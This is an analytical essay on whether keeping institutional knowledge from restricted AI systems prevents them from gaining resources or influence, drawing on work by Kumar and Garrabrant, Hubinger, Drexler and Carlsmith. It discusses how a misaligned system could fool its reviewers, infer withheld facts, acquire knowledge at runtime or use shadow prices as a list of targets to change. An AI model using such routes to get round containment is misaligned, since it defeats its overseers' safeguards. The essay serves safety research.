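# Knowledge of infrastructure, economies and institutions as an enabler of real-world action by restricted AI systems

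## Restricting what an AI system knows

A domain-restricted system is an AI system whose developers confine its training data, inputs and outputs to one technical field, such as protein structure or circuit layout. Most AI programs before large language models were like this, because nobody knew how to build anything much broader. General-purpose models now learn a good deal about the human world from enormous collections of web text. Some safety researchers have proposed restricting systems deliberately, so that a system could become arbitrarily good at engineering without learning what it would need to know about people, firms and governments to cause trouble among them.

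Developers may build a very capable AI system whose objectives differ from the ones they intended, and may not notice in time. Most safety research is about getting the objectives right, and withholding knowledge is a fallback for when that fails. A system with bad aims should find it hard to act on them if it doesn't know how banks, ports or procurement offices work.

That reasoning depends on the claim that institutional knowledge is what turns technical competence into plans that gain resources or influence (the enabling claim). Institutional knowledge is knowledge of how a society arranges its infrastructure, markets, laws and organizations, and of how they respond when someone acts on them. Withholding it greatly improves safety if the enabling claim is true, but otherwise developers give up useful functions for little benefit. Those functions may include engineering and logistics work,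 which may itself depend on institutional knowledge.

### A transit system for a new city

An early argument for withholding knowledge from AI systems concerned knowledge of people rather than institutions. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) warned against building advanced AI around "human models", their term for whatever a system learns about human values, preferences or behaviour. For example, a program that predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome contains a human model.

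In one thought experiment, an advanced system designs the mass transit network for a new city. Its developers are not sure that they have solved the safety problems, so they run it in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) on data about an invented city, and then about stranger ones. The system produces reasonable-looking designs, with metrics and supporting arguments. The developers must then decide whether to give it the real city's data and build what it proposes.

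Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how far reviewers can trust a design that looks good depends on what the system knows about them. The developers can't directly measure whether a design is good, so they judge it by how it looks. If the system knows about transit and nothing about the people checking its work, a design that looks good is fair evidence of a good design. A system that models human approval could also pass the review with a bad design that looks good. Where such a design is easier to produce than a good one, the reviewers should expect the system to fool them. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the outputs and the audit (how much each reveals about the other), which makes the audit less independent.

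They concede that some of this remains even without human models. Developers who reject odd designs and debug until nothing looks odd are selecting for designs that pass inspection. But they expect this pressure, which acts only between versions of the system, to be weaker than optimization inside the system's own search.

Their other main concern is bugs. A good psychological model of humans makes it much easier to break into secure systems, hide activity from developers and manipulate people. Human modelling, they write, is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small implementation mistake could have much worse results than the same mistake in a system without such models.

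Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that the transit example also shows a difficulty with the proposal. People will ride the trains, so it is hard to specify the task without modelling people. More abstract tasks also leak information about people, since a puzzle carries traces of whoever set it. They add that it is not obvious how to use a system without human models well, and they do not present their arguments as decisive.

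Psychology is only part of what leaks. As an illustration, the designer of a real transit system would need to know something like this:

- Land: which parcels lie along each route, who owns them, what the zoning allows, how long compulsory purchase takes and which owners are likely to fight it.
- Budgets: how much money there is for construction and how much for running the trains, when each instalment arrives, and who can vote it down.
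- Building codes: platform widths, escape times, fire ratings, ramp gradients.
- Utilities: where the water mains, sewers, gas pipes and cables run, how much power the nearest substations can spare, and whose consent it takes to move any of it.
- Suppliers: which firms make tunnelling machines, rolling stock and signalling, at what price and with what delay, and which of them has no substitute.

Almost every item is a contingent fact: it could have been otherwise, so nobody can deduce it from general principles. Many are also operational facts, meaning contingent facts about a particular place, firm, person or procedure that can be used directly in a plan.

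Some of this information could be given to the design program without its context. To route a tunnel, the program needs the coordinates of a water main and the clearance around it, but not the fact that the main feeds a hospital or which official approves a diversion. Other information is harder to separate from its context. A construction schedule has to allow for the months a permit takes, and it is difficult to plan around a sole supplier without revealing that there is only one. These details are useful to the engineer, but would also be useful to anybody looking for leverage over the city.

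The audit argument, which concerns systems fooling their reviewers, does not apply neatly to knowledge of infrastructure, economies and institutions. A map of substations would not much help a system fool a reviewer about a timetable. Any reason to withhold the map lies in what the system could do with it, or what someone could do with the system's plan. Unlike the worry about fooled reviewers, that reason depends on the claim that such knowledge enables real-world action.

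### Two designs for a restricted system

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a scheme called STEM AI, in which developers train a model in a sandbox, purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They also inspect the model's internal workings with transparency tools to check that its reasoning stays inside the sandbox. The hope is that the system will be very good at solving technical problems but far less able to trick people, because it has no detailed model of them.

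Hubinger acknowledges several weaknesses in the scheme. He thinks the best possible STEM solvers, in the limit of training, would likely have instrumental goals that put them at odds with humans, so the scheme depends on other measures to stop training from producing such solvers. The sandbox is also incomplete, because a model that considers only what is inside it could still create further models that consider what is outside. Confining the system to STEM problems could greatly limit its usefulness. Because its safety comes from not modelling people, it also cannot help researchers align later systems with people. It might therefore produce technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it more likely to be safe.

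He answers the charge of uselessness by pointing to protein folding and nanotechnology, where the economic gains could exceed those from any other form of advanced AI and might even give the system's owners a decisive strategic advantage. This is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the enabling claim, because a system with no knowledge of institutions could still produce output that brings enormous power. Presumably the owners supply that knowledge, since they know how to patent, manufacture and sell. It therefore matters whether the claim is about what a system can gain alone or what people can gain with its designs.

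This approach also depends heavily on the problem being abstract. A chemist can pose a protein-folding problem as a sequence of amino acids and leave out the rest of the world, but nobody can pose the transit problem without including facts about the world.

An older proposal, Drexler's (2015) *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, comes closer to practical engineering. Drexler assumed that AI systems can already improve themselves recursively, that their workings are opaque, that commercial pressure ensures people will use them, and that nobody has fully solved the control problem. He contrasted two paths from there. On the dangerous path, a superintelligent system emerges from unguided self-improvement, gains broad knowledge of the world, develops long-range goals, makes plans of global scope and carries them out. On the safer path, developers produce learners with as little content as possible,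 tutor them in specialized subjects and have them deliver answers to set tasks. Broad world knowledge comes before the goals and plans on the dangerous path, which makes this an early relative of the claim that such knowledge enables real-world action.

The "MDL" of the title stands for minimum description length. An AI system rewrites a learning system to be as compact as possible, on condition that the result can still learn what the tests require. Drexler writes the step as an operator:

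Improve(initial-AI, initial-AI, metric(tasks, min-MDL)) → MDL-distilled-AI

The first argument is the system that does the rewriting, the second is the system being rewritten (here the same one), and the third is the metric. The rewriting removes vocabulary, which is bulky and easy to teach again later. It also removes the facts that fill most academic fields, which a learner could not guess without being told. This leaves little more than an ability to learn, and the developers decide what information to add. Drexler calls this control over incoming information "knowledge metering".

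He offers five techniques for use together. The right-hand column below applies each to the transit designer, which is not his example.

| Technique | What it is for | In the transit case |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence distillation | Controls what the system contains at the start | The learner arrives knowing no city, language or law |
| Knowledge metering | Controls what enters during learning | Developers choose which surveys, codes and price lists it studies |
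| Checkpoint/restart | Controls what it retains | After each job the system returns to a saved earlier state |
| Focused curricula | Trains narrow specialists | One specialist learns tunnels, another learns power supply |
| Modular architectures | Combines specialists for practical work | The specialists exchange specifications through fixed interfaces |

An appendix sketches an engineering system built from such parts. Drexler recognizes that tasks in some fields will carry information about apparently unrelated aspects of the outside world. He replies that this information need not accumulate, because the system can start each task from the same fixed state. That would stop the transit designer from building up knowledge city by city, but it would not restrict what the system knows while it works on one city with access to the whole file.

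Another gap is that a system could infer knowledge it was not given. How much it could work out from samples of informal world knowledge "may be extraordinarily hard to judge", he writes. He also says that the techniques cannot ensure safety by themselves, because someone could assemble narrow specialists into a system with effectively unconstrained abilities. For example, specialists in land, budgets, codes, utilities and suppliers, with one more to coordinate them, would together know everything on the transit list.

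### Strategic awareness

A system can know many facts about a city without being able to represent what control over any of it would be worth. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) calls the ability to represent this strategic awareness, and treats it as a matter of degree. A planning system has it if the models it plans with are broad, informed and sophisticated enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping different forms of power over humans and the real-world environment. Loosely, such a system could answer questions like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a human can, and would use the same models to plan.

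On Carlsmith's account, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a planner because it picks moves using a model of where they lead. It lacks strategic awareness because that model covers only the game board. Acquiring more computers might well improve its play, but the model doesn't represent computers. He thinks self-driving cars lack strategic awareness too, though he notes that he has not investigated this. As he understands them, they combine route planning over a fairly impoverished model of the world with short-term predictions of what others on the road will do, and neither is broad enough for answering questions about power.

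The car's maps contain many contingent facts, such as where the streets are, but the car has no understanding of what closing a street would achieve. Another system could conceivably understand that money and allies are useful without knowing the name of a single bank. Institutional knowledge includes both particular facts and an understanding of how institutions respond, and it is an open question which contributes more to a system's ability to act in the world.

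Keeping strategic awareness out of an AI system may be difficult. Carlsmith expects it to appear mainly because it is useful for so many of the tasks people want done. Training on large bodies of internet text also seems to him ill-suited to limiting it, and a sophisticated system might infer something strategically important from a source that looked harmless to everyone who checked it. But he thinks arguments of the form "humans use ability Y to do X, so an AI that does X will need Y" have a poor record. For example, one might have expected driving to require a big-picture understanding of what is going on, but self-driving cars work without much of it. It is similarly uncertain whether an AI system must understand city politics to design transit or to acquire a hold over a city.

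### How strong a claim?

The claim that institutional knowledge enables real-world action has three versions, which differ in strength and need different evidence. C stands for technical competence, K for institutional knowledge, and G for the event that a plan gains resources or influence.

On the necessity reading, competence almost never leads to influence without institutional knowledge, so P(G | C, no K) is close to zero. A transit design program that is given only coordinates, loads and clearances would never produce a plan that gives anyone influence over the city. A single clear counterexample would refute this. Suppose the program runs every line through one interchange because that layout is cheapest. The interchange is then a chokepoint, a component whose loss or control affects many others, and whoever runs it has gained influence, even though the program had no information about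 institutions.

The sufficiency reading holds that adding the knowledge is enough once competence is present, so P(G | C, K) is close to one. The difficulty is that an actor also needs standing, meaning the legal capacity, accounts, money and credentials that others require before they will deal with it. A system may know which office grants tunnelling permits and still be unable to apply for one.

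On the graded reading, P(G | C, K) only rises as K grows, so each addition of knowledge improves the odds. This is the most plausible of the three readings, but the least informative until someone estimates the size of the increase. Fire codes might add very little and the names of sole suppliers a lot, in which case developers could release the codes and withhold the names.

What a developer should do depends on how this knowledge enables action. If a system can't act in the world without it, a restriction that holds is a safeguard by itself. If the knowledge is enough for a system to act, one leak could undo all the protection. If it only makes action easier by degrees, restricting it gives up some usefulness for some safety, which may or may not be worthwhile.

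Theory can establish what no system could deduce, however capable, but it is a poor guide to how far a capable system could get by guessing. Controlled experiments suit the graded reading best, because researchers can hold competence fixed, vary the knowledge and count successes, but they usually have to use a toy market or a set of test questions instead of a city. Studying the software that engineers and logistics planners already use shows how much of their work can be done without institutional knowledge, which is more relevant to how much usefulness restriction would sacrifice than to how much danger it would prevent. Historical weapons programmes and industrial build-ups had real stakes and left long records, but the planners had lived among institutions all their lives, and historians can't rerun a programme with that knowledge removed. In field trials, AI agents deal with real customers,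 suppliers and money. Since agents built on general-purpose models already know a great deal about the world, these trials test fairly directly whether such knowledge is sufficient for real-world action, but when an agent fails, researchers still have to determine whether it lacked a fact, the standing to act on it, or competence. Trials that randomly assign AI help to people can measure how much a plan helps the person who has to carry it out, but every participant already knows how to open an account and place an order.

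## The theoretical argument that plans need particular facts

Developers who withhold knowledge from an AI system are relying on it not to work out the missing facts itself. Drexler argues that plans for acting in the world contain many such facts, and that intelligence alone would not recover most of them.

1. Infants start without a word of any language and can learn any of them, so a general ability to learn does not require a vocabulary.
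2. A learner can't guess the vocabulary either. With nothing to go on, it has no reason to prefer an English dictionary to one in Chinese, Klingon or Chicomuceltec (an extinct Mayan language). Words are contingent facts, and nobody can infer them from sources that contain no language.
3. Most of the content of academic fields is similar, for instance in the biosciences. Even chemistry depends on physical quantities such as the mass of the electron.
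4. A plan consists of information too. If it is specific and aims at something in the outside world, much of that information must be contingent.
5. Compressing a learner as far as possible therefore tends to remove such plans, because it can learn without them. Knowledge metering can then keep out the facts that new plans would need.

He considers the objection that a hostile system might hide a plan inside machinery that it really uses. He replies that the system doing the compression could build new, compact machinery for the same job, so people could discard the old version without understanding it. This assumes that the compressing system is not also hostile. If that is in doubt, he suggests restarting from an earlier checkpoint that caused no concern.

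*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues more broadly that information absent from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will also be absent from its internal state and outputs. A system can infer some missing information, but only within limits. No system could infer a Wikipedia article from physics that contains no language. Keeping information out of both training and use is difficult because each job brings its own facts.

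A more recent theorem supports part of this from another direction. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned how that environment responds to its actions. They describe goals by their depth n, the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order, and competence by a failure rate δ relative to the best possible agent. Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can query the agent can then recover an estimate P̂ with

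|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a 50% chance of happening and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.25 for ten-step goals and 0.07 for hundred-step goals. An agent that is good at long plans must therefore know about its surroundings, but one that is good only at short plans may know them quite roughly.

It is unclear how far this applies to institutions. The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent sees in full and whose rules never change. It also allows the agent to be ignorant of rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover anything useful from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. Such an agent is arguably closer to a design program that answers once and stops. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to somewhat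 less general agents and to environments that the agent sees only in part.

Making the system more intelligent does not obviously help either. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) uses a Bayesian model of a reasoning agent to argue that self-modification alone can improve the agent's predictions only to a limited extent, and that access to data deserves more concern.

However, someone can make a plan before knowing every fact needed to carry it out. Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, a thesis on how computers could reason about what an agent has to know before it acts, uses the example of a locked safe. Someone who knows that dialling the combination will open the safe, but doesn't know the combination, can't open it yet. If he has the combination on a piece of paper, though, he can already plan to read the paper and then dial.

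A planner can similarly decide to find out who approves purchases and then send that person the contract. A sealed system can't find out who that is, but one with a search engine, a set of documents or somebody to ask can do so by runtime acquisition, which means gaining knowledge while at work instead of in training. For practical systems, this possibility is probably the most serious gap in the argument from contingent facts.

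### Guessing ten facts

A system that can't look facts up might still guess them. Suppose a plan depends on ten facts, such as which office to apply to, which form to use and who has to sign, and each fact has four equally likely values. A blind guess at all ten has a 1 in 1,048,576 (4¹⁰) chance of being right. If the system can test each fact separately, it needs an average of 2.5 tries per fact, or 25 in all, because the right value is equally likely to be the first, second, third or fourth it tries.

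The calculation is a smaller version of one in Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Finding the combination by blind search takes fifty billion billion tries on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes about five hundred.

The fall from a million tries to 25 assumes that the consequences of failure are small enough for the planner to try again, that each failure shows which fact was wrong, and that the facts stay the same during testing. Institutions vary a lot in how much they explain a failure. If a planning office returned an application with every mistake marked, the planner could correct all ten facts within four submissions. The planner would learn almost nothing from a bank that closed its account without giving a reason.

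If one failure ends the attempt, perhaps because the bank freezes the only account, testing each fact separately no longer helps. The planner has to get every fact right the first time, and its chance of doing so is again one in 1,048,576. A planner that can survive three failures, and can still test each fact separately, succeeds in about one in 3,700 attempts. It needs to be able to survive fifteen to have a better than even chance.

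Partial knowledge changes these figures, but by very different amounts:

| What the planner knows | Chance of success if one failure ends the attempt | Average tries if tests are separate and cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,048,576 | 25 |
| Enough to rule out two of the four values for every fact | 1 in 1,024 | 15 |
| Enough to pick the right value nine times in ten | About 35% | 12 |
| Eight of the ten facts | 1 in 16 | 5 |

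The third row assumes that mistakes are independent and that the other three values are equally likely. Knowing more in advance saves the planner some time when it can easily try again, but can turn a hopeless plan into a plausible one when a single mistake ends the attempt. Withholding knowledge should therefore be most valuable around institutions that penalize the first mistake, and much less valuable around those that explain what went wrong.

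The million-to-one figure also applies only to facts as arbitrary as the combination of a safe. Simon noted that his estimate may be too high because it treats every arrangement as equally probable. Many institutional facts are easier to guess. For example, large firms tend to have a finance department, and its head can probably sign on the firm's behalf.

There is a general limit behind these calculations. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that a controller which observes a system can reduce the uncertainty about its state by at most

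ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

Here ΔH(open) is the largest reduction that blind action can achieve, and I(X; C) is the information that the controller has gathered about the system. Each bit gathered adds at most one bit to the possible reduction. Picking out one of four values takes two bits, so the ten facts require 20 bits. The theorem concerns physical systems, so applying it to a plan is only an analogy.

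The blind term is easy to overlook. In one of their examples, the controller can only leave a binary switch alone or flip it, so it can't reliably set the switch without knowing its position. If the controller could force the switch into one position from either starting point, it would need no information.

Institutions offer many actions like that. A buyer who doesn't know which firms make tunnelling machines can publish a tender and wait for them to apply. The buyer can also send a contract to a supplier's general address and ask for someone with authority to sign it. Most organizations want strangers to be able to deal with them, so a plan for ordinary business may need far fewer than 20 bits. This doesn't apply to a plan that the organization would resist if it understood it, because nobody at the general address would help.

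### Four levels of knowledge

Some kinds of knowledge are easier for a planner to guess than others, and some stay useful for longer. The table below separates four levels of knowledge, using the purchase of a tunnelling machine for the transit network as an example. The lifetimes are rough judgements.

| Level | Example | What it permits | How a planner gets it | How long it lasts | Can a planner infer it from the level above? |
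|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General economic and legal theory | A contract normally binds a company only if someone with authority agrees to it | Working out which facts a plan needs | Textbooks, and for some economics just reasoning | Decades | This is the top level |
| Public facts about institutions | The supplier is a limited company, and a public register names its directors | Finding the right organization and office | Registers, statutes, annual reports, news | Months or years | No, though theory suggests what to look up |
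| Operational facts | The deputy head of sales may sign contracts up to a certain value | Writing a step that somebody can carry out | Internal documents, staff, past dealings, trial and error | Weeks or years | Rarely, though public facts narrow the guesses |
| Live state of a system | She is away this week, and another buyer has just taken the factory's next free slot | Choosing when to act, and noticing that a plan has failed | Sensors, data feeds, a telephone call | Minutes or days | No, only a forecast |

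A person can master a general theory such as contract law and still not know who may sign for a particular firm. They would know that an agent needs authority to make a deal, and that in many legal systems a firm may have to honour a deal an employee made without authority if the firm led the other side to believe the employee had it. A public register narrows the search by naming the directors, but they may have delegated purchases and sales to other people, and they need not publish the arrangement.

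Moore draws the same distinction for actions in general. A person who knows how to dial combinations knows how to open a particular safe only if he also knows which safe it is and which numbers to dial.

Facts lower in the table are more directly useful in a plan, harder to deduce and usually quicker to go out of date. This somewhat helps a policy of withholding them, because a system that learned last year's signatories and delivery slots would often be wrong about them now. But honest engineers also need current prices, so the developers of a useful system will want to connect it to current sources. Once they do, it no longer matters much that its training data is out of date.

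Physical infrastructure is an important exception. A substation may stay in the same place for fifty years, so a developer who withholds its location can't count on that fact going out of date, and a single leak may be enough to undo the restriction. Reviews of published maps have tried to judge how much such operational facts help an attacker.

### Whether general theory is harmless

One could conclude that developers can safely teach a system economics and law as long as they keep to generalities. A plan based only on theory has no target, because theory doesn't cover particular firms, officials or buildings. If the ten facts really are arbitrary, a planner that has studied only theory still has a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right.

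The reply is that theory tells a planner which facts to look for. Suppose a city's files contain 1,000 facts, each with four possible values, and only ten of those facts matter to the plan. A planner that knows which ten matter can find their values in about 25 tests, while one that doesn't may have to test all 1,000 facts, which takes about 2,500 tests.

Theory also lets a planner interpret what it finds. In Moore's example, a person who watches litmus paper change colour learns nothing about the solution unless he knows how the colour depends on acidity. A supplier that suddenly demands payment in advance may be short of cash, or may suspect that the buyer is, but a planner with no concept of credit would see only that the payment terms had changed.

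This fits Simon's account of problem solving as trial and error plus selectivity, in which rules of thumb suggest what to try first. He traces the selectivity to the results of earlier trials and to experience with similar problems. A system can get much of that experience from a textbook.

Which side is right depends mostly on what information the system can get. General theory adds fairly little to a sealed system that returns one design without feedback, because the system can't look up the facts that theory shows are needed. If the system can search or question a person, theory could easily be scarcer than particular facts, since a single query would supply many of them. General theory is also a large part of what a system would need for strategic awareness.

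Theory is probably also the hardest of the four levels to withhold. A system that was very good at mathematics could derive a fair amount of auction theory or price theory once it assumed other agents with preferences and limited budgets, but it could not derive the Japanese law of agency. It might therefore be impossible for a developer to keep a capable system ignorant of economics, while the developer would at least have a chance of keeping it ignorant of a particular firm's signing rules.

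Drexler later put less weight on ignorance. In the 2019 report he pointed out that machine translation benefits from knowledge of almost everything people write about, yet a translation system only turns one string of text into another. He expected broad knowledge to be valuable, and not threatening in itself, for tasks from driving cars to engineering urban transportation systems. But he thought similar understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximize profit without constraints.

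On this view, bounding a system's task matters more than bounding its knowledge. This is consistent with his earlier argument, which was about what a system can't do without knowledge, but it weakens the case for giving up a lot to withhold knowledge from a system that designs transit. However, the view relies on training to keep the system to its task, and developers who withhold knowledge as a fallback do so because they aren't sure training will do that.

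### Knowledge without standing

Someone with a complete and current plan may still be unable to carry it out. Moore separates the information that a plan requires from its physical prerequisites. In his example, John can open the safe if he knows the combination and is in the same place as the safe. In dealings with institutions, the closest equivalent to being in the same place as the safe is having the required standing. A planner may know that the supplier wants a 10% deposit from a registered company, but have neither a registered company nor the money for the deposit.

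Inference cannot produce standing, and guessing usually can't either. The exception is a credential made of information, such as a password, which is both an operational fact and a form of standing.

Knowledge and standing can each lead to the other, however. Someone who knows how to register a company can gain legal capacity by doing so, and a registered bidder may receive tender documents that outsiders never see. Standing also determines how many mistakes an actor can make and still continue. A large contractor can carry on after 25 rejected applications, whereas an actor with a single account may get only one try. Knowledge that is sufficient for the contractor could therefore be nearly worthless to the other actor.

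An AI system can also rely on the standing of an implementer, a person or organization that carries out the system's designs or advice. If a city's transport authority follows the system's plan, it can use its own accounts and legal powers to do so.

This complicates the enabling claim, because P(G | C, K), the chance that a competent and knowledgeable actor's plan gains resources or influence, averages over actors with and without standing. If an AI agent fails because no bank will give it an account, that is weak evidence that knowledge doesn't matter. If a person with a company and a credit line succeeds using the same advice, that is equally weak evidence about what the system could do alone.

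### How far inference reaches

The argument from contingent facts is strongest for a system that starts with almost no knowledge. Useful specialist systems have to learn something, and what they learn may contain clues to what their developers left out. Drexler warned that it may be extremely hard to judge how much a system could infer, but he was fairly unconcerned about some engineering fields. A system specializing in hypersonic aircraft could learn about structures, heat and aerodynamics, and keeping language, politics and geophysics out of its training might take some care but need not always be difficult.

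A system that designs transit is a harder case. Suppose its specification gives a track gauge of 1,067 millimetres and a mains frequency of 60 hertz. With a table of the world's railways and power grids, the system could use those two numbers to narrow the city down to a short list of places that includes western Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. Whether the specification reveals the country therefore depends on what else the system has learned, and a reviewer who checked the specification and the table separately might see no harm in either. Reviewing documents in combination would mean checking 499,500 pairs in a training set of 1,000 documents, as well as any larger groups.

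Drexler suggests compressing a specialist a second time after it has been taught, so that it keeps what the job requires but can no longer learn. This would stop it from accumulating inferences across jobs, but would also make it less useful in a city unlike those it had studied. He leaves open the question of when inference from a body of knowledge might produce unexpected knowledge, and perhaps unexpected capabilities. Researchers have since tested how well language models infer facts missing from their training data.

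## What prices and cost functions tell a design optimizer

Most engineering designs have to be affordable, so developers who withhold nearly everything else from a design system will probably still give it costs. A design optimizer is a program that searches possible designs for the best one by some measure. That measure is often a cost function, which takes a description of a design and returns one number, usually in money. The general form of the problem is

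minimize f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m

where x describes the design, f₀ is the cost function, and each fᵢ is a quantity, such as the stress in a beam, that has to stay within a limit bᵢ. Textbooks on optimization rarely discuss how to get a real problem into this form, as *Efficiency Is the Enemy*, a chapter on optimality models, points out. Whoever does it has to decide what counts as a cost and which limits apply. A lot of institutional knowledge can go into the problem at that stage without the optimizer ever receiving it as such.

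Suppose the optimizer has to choose a roof for a station in the new city's transit network. A steel roof takes 50 tonnes of steel and 600 hours of labour. A concrete roof takes 200 cubic metres of concrete, 12 tonnes of reinforcing steel and 1,400 hours. Labour costs $50 an hour, concrete costs $180 a cubic metre, and steel costs p dollars a tonne. The total costs are then

steel roof: 50p + 30,000
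concrete roof: 12p + 106,000

These are equal when steel costs $2,000 a tonne. At $1,600 the steel roof is cheaper ($110,000 against $125,200), and at $2,400 the concrete one is ($134,800 against $150,000). A price of $2,400 might break down as follows, in invented but plausible figures:

| Part of the price | Dollars per tonne | Facts behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Materials and energy | 800 | The mill's contracts for ore and electricity |
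| Wages | 350 | The local labour market and union agreements |
| Regulation | 150 | Pollution limits and safety rules |
| Subsidy | −100 | A government that wants to keep the mill open |
| Scarcity | 200 | More orders than the mills can fill |
| Transport | 200 | Distance, fuel, port capacity |
| Tariff | 800 | A 50% duty on the $1,600 so far |
| Total | 2,400 | |

The optimizer accounts for all of these facts when it uses the total, but it can't infer any of them from the total alone, because many other combinations also add up to $2,400. If the government dropped the tariff and a mill closure added $800 to the scarcity margin instead, the optimizer would choose the same roof.

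### Hayek's tin

Hayek (1945), an economist, argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the main function of prices is to communicate information. He was writing against central planning, whose advocates he thought had overlooked knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", which isn't scientific. For example, a shipper may make a living from knowing which steamers are travelling half empty. Millions of people each hold a little of this knowledge, and no central authority could gather it all.

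In his best-known example, either someone finds a new use for tin or a source of tin disappears. Either way, the price rises and people who use tin start to economize on it. Most of them never find out which happened, and they don't need to. The effect then spreads to tin's substitutes, and to the substitutes for those, through people who mostly know nothing about the original cause.

Hayek also argued that the number measuring a resource's scarcity can't be derived from any property of the resource itself. An optimizer could model the metallurgy of tin perfectly and still not know what tin costs. A price is therefore a contingent fact, like the vocabulary in Drexler's argument, but it summarizes many others.

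This is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict a design system, because the optimizer can choose the roof without any information about customs law. The only input it needs is whether steel costs more or less than $2,000 a tonne.

However, a price can be an inadequate summary in several ways. Hayek conceded that prices work less well when they are rigid, although other contract terms may then change. If a mill keeps its price at $1,600 but makes customers wait a year, an optimizer given only the price would still specify steel. The price also doesn't show whether there is only one supplier. And if the transit network needs a large share of the region's steel, its own orders will push up the price the design relied on. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012), an essay on whether computers could plan an economy, calls the conditions under which prices are all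 a decision-maker needs "so extreme as to be absurd".

### Shadow prices

An optimizer can also produce prices of its own. Suppose a factory makes wall panels and tunnel rings for the network. It earns $3,000 on each batch of panels and $5,000 on each batch of rings, and every week it makes x batches of panels and y batches of rings. In thousands of dollars, the factory wants to

maximize 3x + 5y
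subject to x ≤ 4 (panel moulds)
2y ≤ 12 (hours on a press that only the rings need)
3x + 2y ≤ 18 (tonnes of steel)

with neither x nor y negative. This is a linear programme, because the objective and all the limits are weighted sums of the variables. Rings earn more per tonne of steel than panels do, so the factory makes as many as the press allows, which is six batches. These use 12 tonnes of steel. The other 6 tonnes are enough for two batches of panels, so the optimum is x = 2, y = 6, with a value of 36.

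The shadow price of an input is the gain in the objective from one more unit of it. Solving the problem again with each limit raised by one gives:

| Extra unit | New plan | New value | Shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more panel mould | x = 2, y = 6 | 36 | 0 |
| One more press hour | x = 1⅔, y = 6½ | 37.5 | 1.5 |
| One more tonne of steel | x = 2⅓, y = 6 | 37 | 1 |

The extra press hour makes half a batch of rings, worth 2.5, but these rings use a tonne of steel that would have earned 1 in panels.

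There is also a way to find all three numbers at once. Let a, b and c be the prices of a mould, a press hour and a tonne of steel. The task is to make the total value of the inputs, 4a + 12b + 18c, as small as possible, on condition that the inputs to each batch are worth at least what the batch earns:

a + 3c ≥ 3 for panels
2b + 2c ≥ 5 for rings

Two moulds are idle, so a = 0. The factory makes both products, so both conditions hold exactly, which gives c = 1 and b = 1.5. The inputs are then worth 0 + 18 + 18 = 36, the same as the output.

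Shadow prices let the optimizer judge a new proposal without reconsidering the whole plan. Suppose a proposed drain cover earns 4 per batch and takes one press hour, worth 1.5, and three tonnes of steel, worth 3 in total. The inputs are worth 4.5, so the factory should turn it down. Hayek thought that even a single mind with all the data would need numbers like these. Shadow prices hold only for fairly small changes. Above 24 tonnes of steel a week, the factory runs out of moulds, so another tonne is worth nothing.

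The zero means that moulds aren't scarce under the current plan. The 1.5 means that the factory should pay up to $1,500 for another hour on the press, and the 1 means that another tonne of steel is worth $1,000, on top of any ordinary price already deducted from the earnings. But the numbers don't show who owns the press, where the steel is or which laws apply to either. The 12-hour limit on the press might come from overheating, a labour contract or a city noise by-law, and the 18-tonne limit on steel might come from the yard's capacity or an import quota.

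Shalizi notes that a linear programme can include a limit on pollution like any other limit, and the limit's shadow price is then how much more the economy could produce if it were allowed to pollute slightly more. Similarly, if the 12-hour limit is a noise by-law, the optimizer has calculated what an exemption would be worth without any information about by-laws or councils. Its shadow prices are, in effect, a ranked list of the things most worth acquiring or changing. The list doesn't include how to acquire or change them. Institutional knowledge would fill that gap, and an implementer who reads the list may already have that knowledge.

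### What a history of prices gives away

Developers may want to supply several years of prices, for instance so that the optimizer can avoid materials with volatile prices, but a price history reveals more than a single price does. Hayek observed that transport costs connect local prices, so a system could estimate freight costs from price differences between towns, and perhaps rough distances from the freight costs. Electricity prices that dip every Friday and Saturday suggest a country with a Friday–Saturday weekend.

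Taxes can show up too. Suppose a foreign mill charges $1,000 a tonne one month and $1,400 the next, while the delivered price in the city goes from $1,800 to $2,400. Both months fit

delivered price = 1.5 × mill price + 300

A system that has learned what tariffs are might read this as $200 of freight and a 50% duty on the total, since 1.5 × (mill price + 200) gives the same line. This happens to be right for the steel in the earlier table. But a 25% duty followed by a 20% dealer's markup would also multiply the price by 1.5, and more months of prices on the same line wouldn't distinguish the two. If the government abolished the duty, the multiplier would fall to 1 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. To draw the right conclusion, the system would need to know that the duty had been abolished, which it couldn't learn from the prices.

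In Hayek's example of tin, the system can't tell from a higher price alone whether demand rose or supply fell. If it also has the quantities sold, it can make a reasonable guess, because sales normally rise when demand rises and fall when supply falls. This fails when both change at once. Two prices that move together may belong to a product and its raw material, or to two unrelated products that both take a lot of gas to make. A price that never moves could mean that supply is steady, or that the price is controlled and buyers are queuing. A system that could set prices itself and watch the response, as some learning algorithms do, could settle more of these questions.

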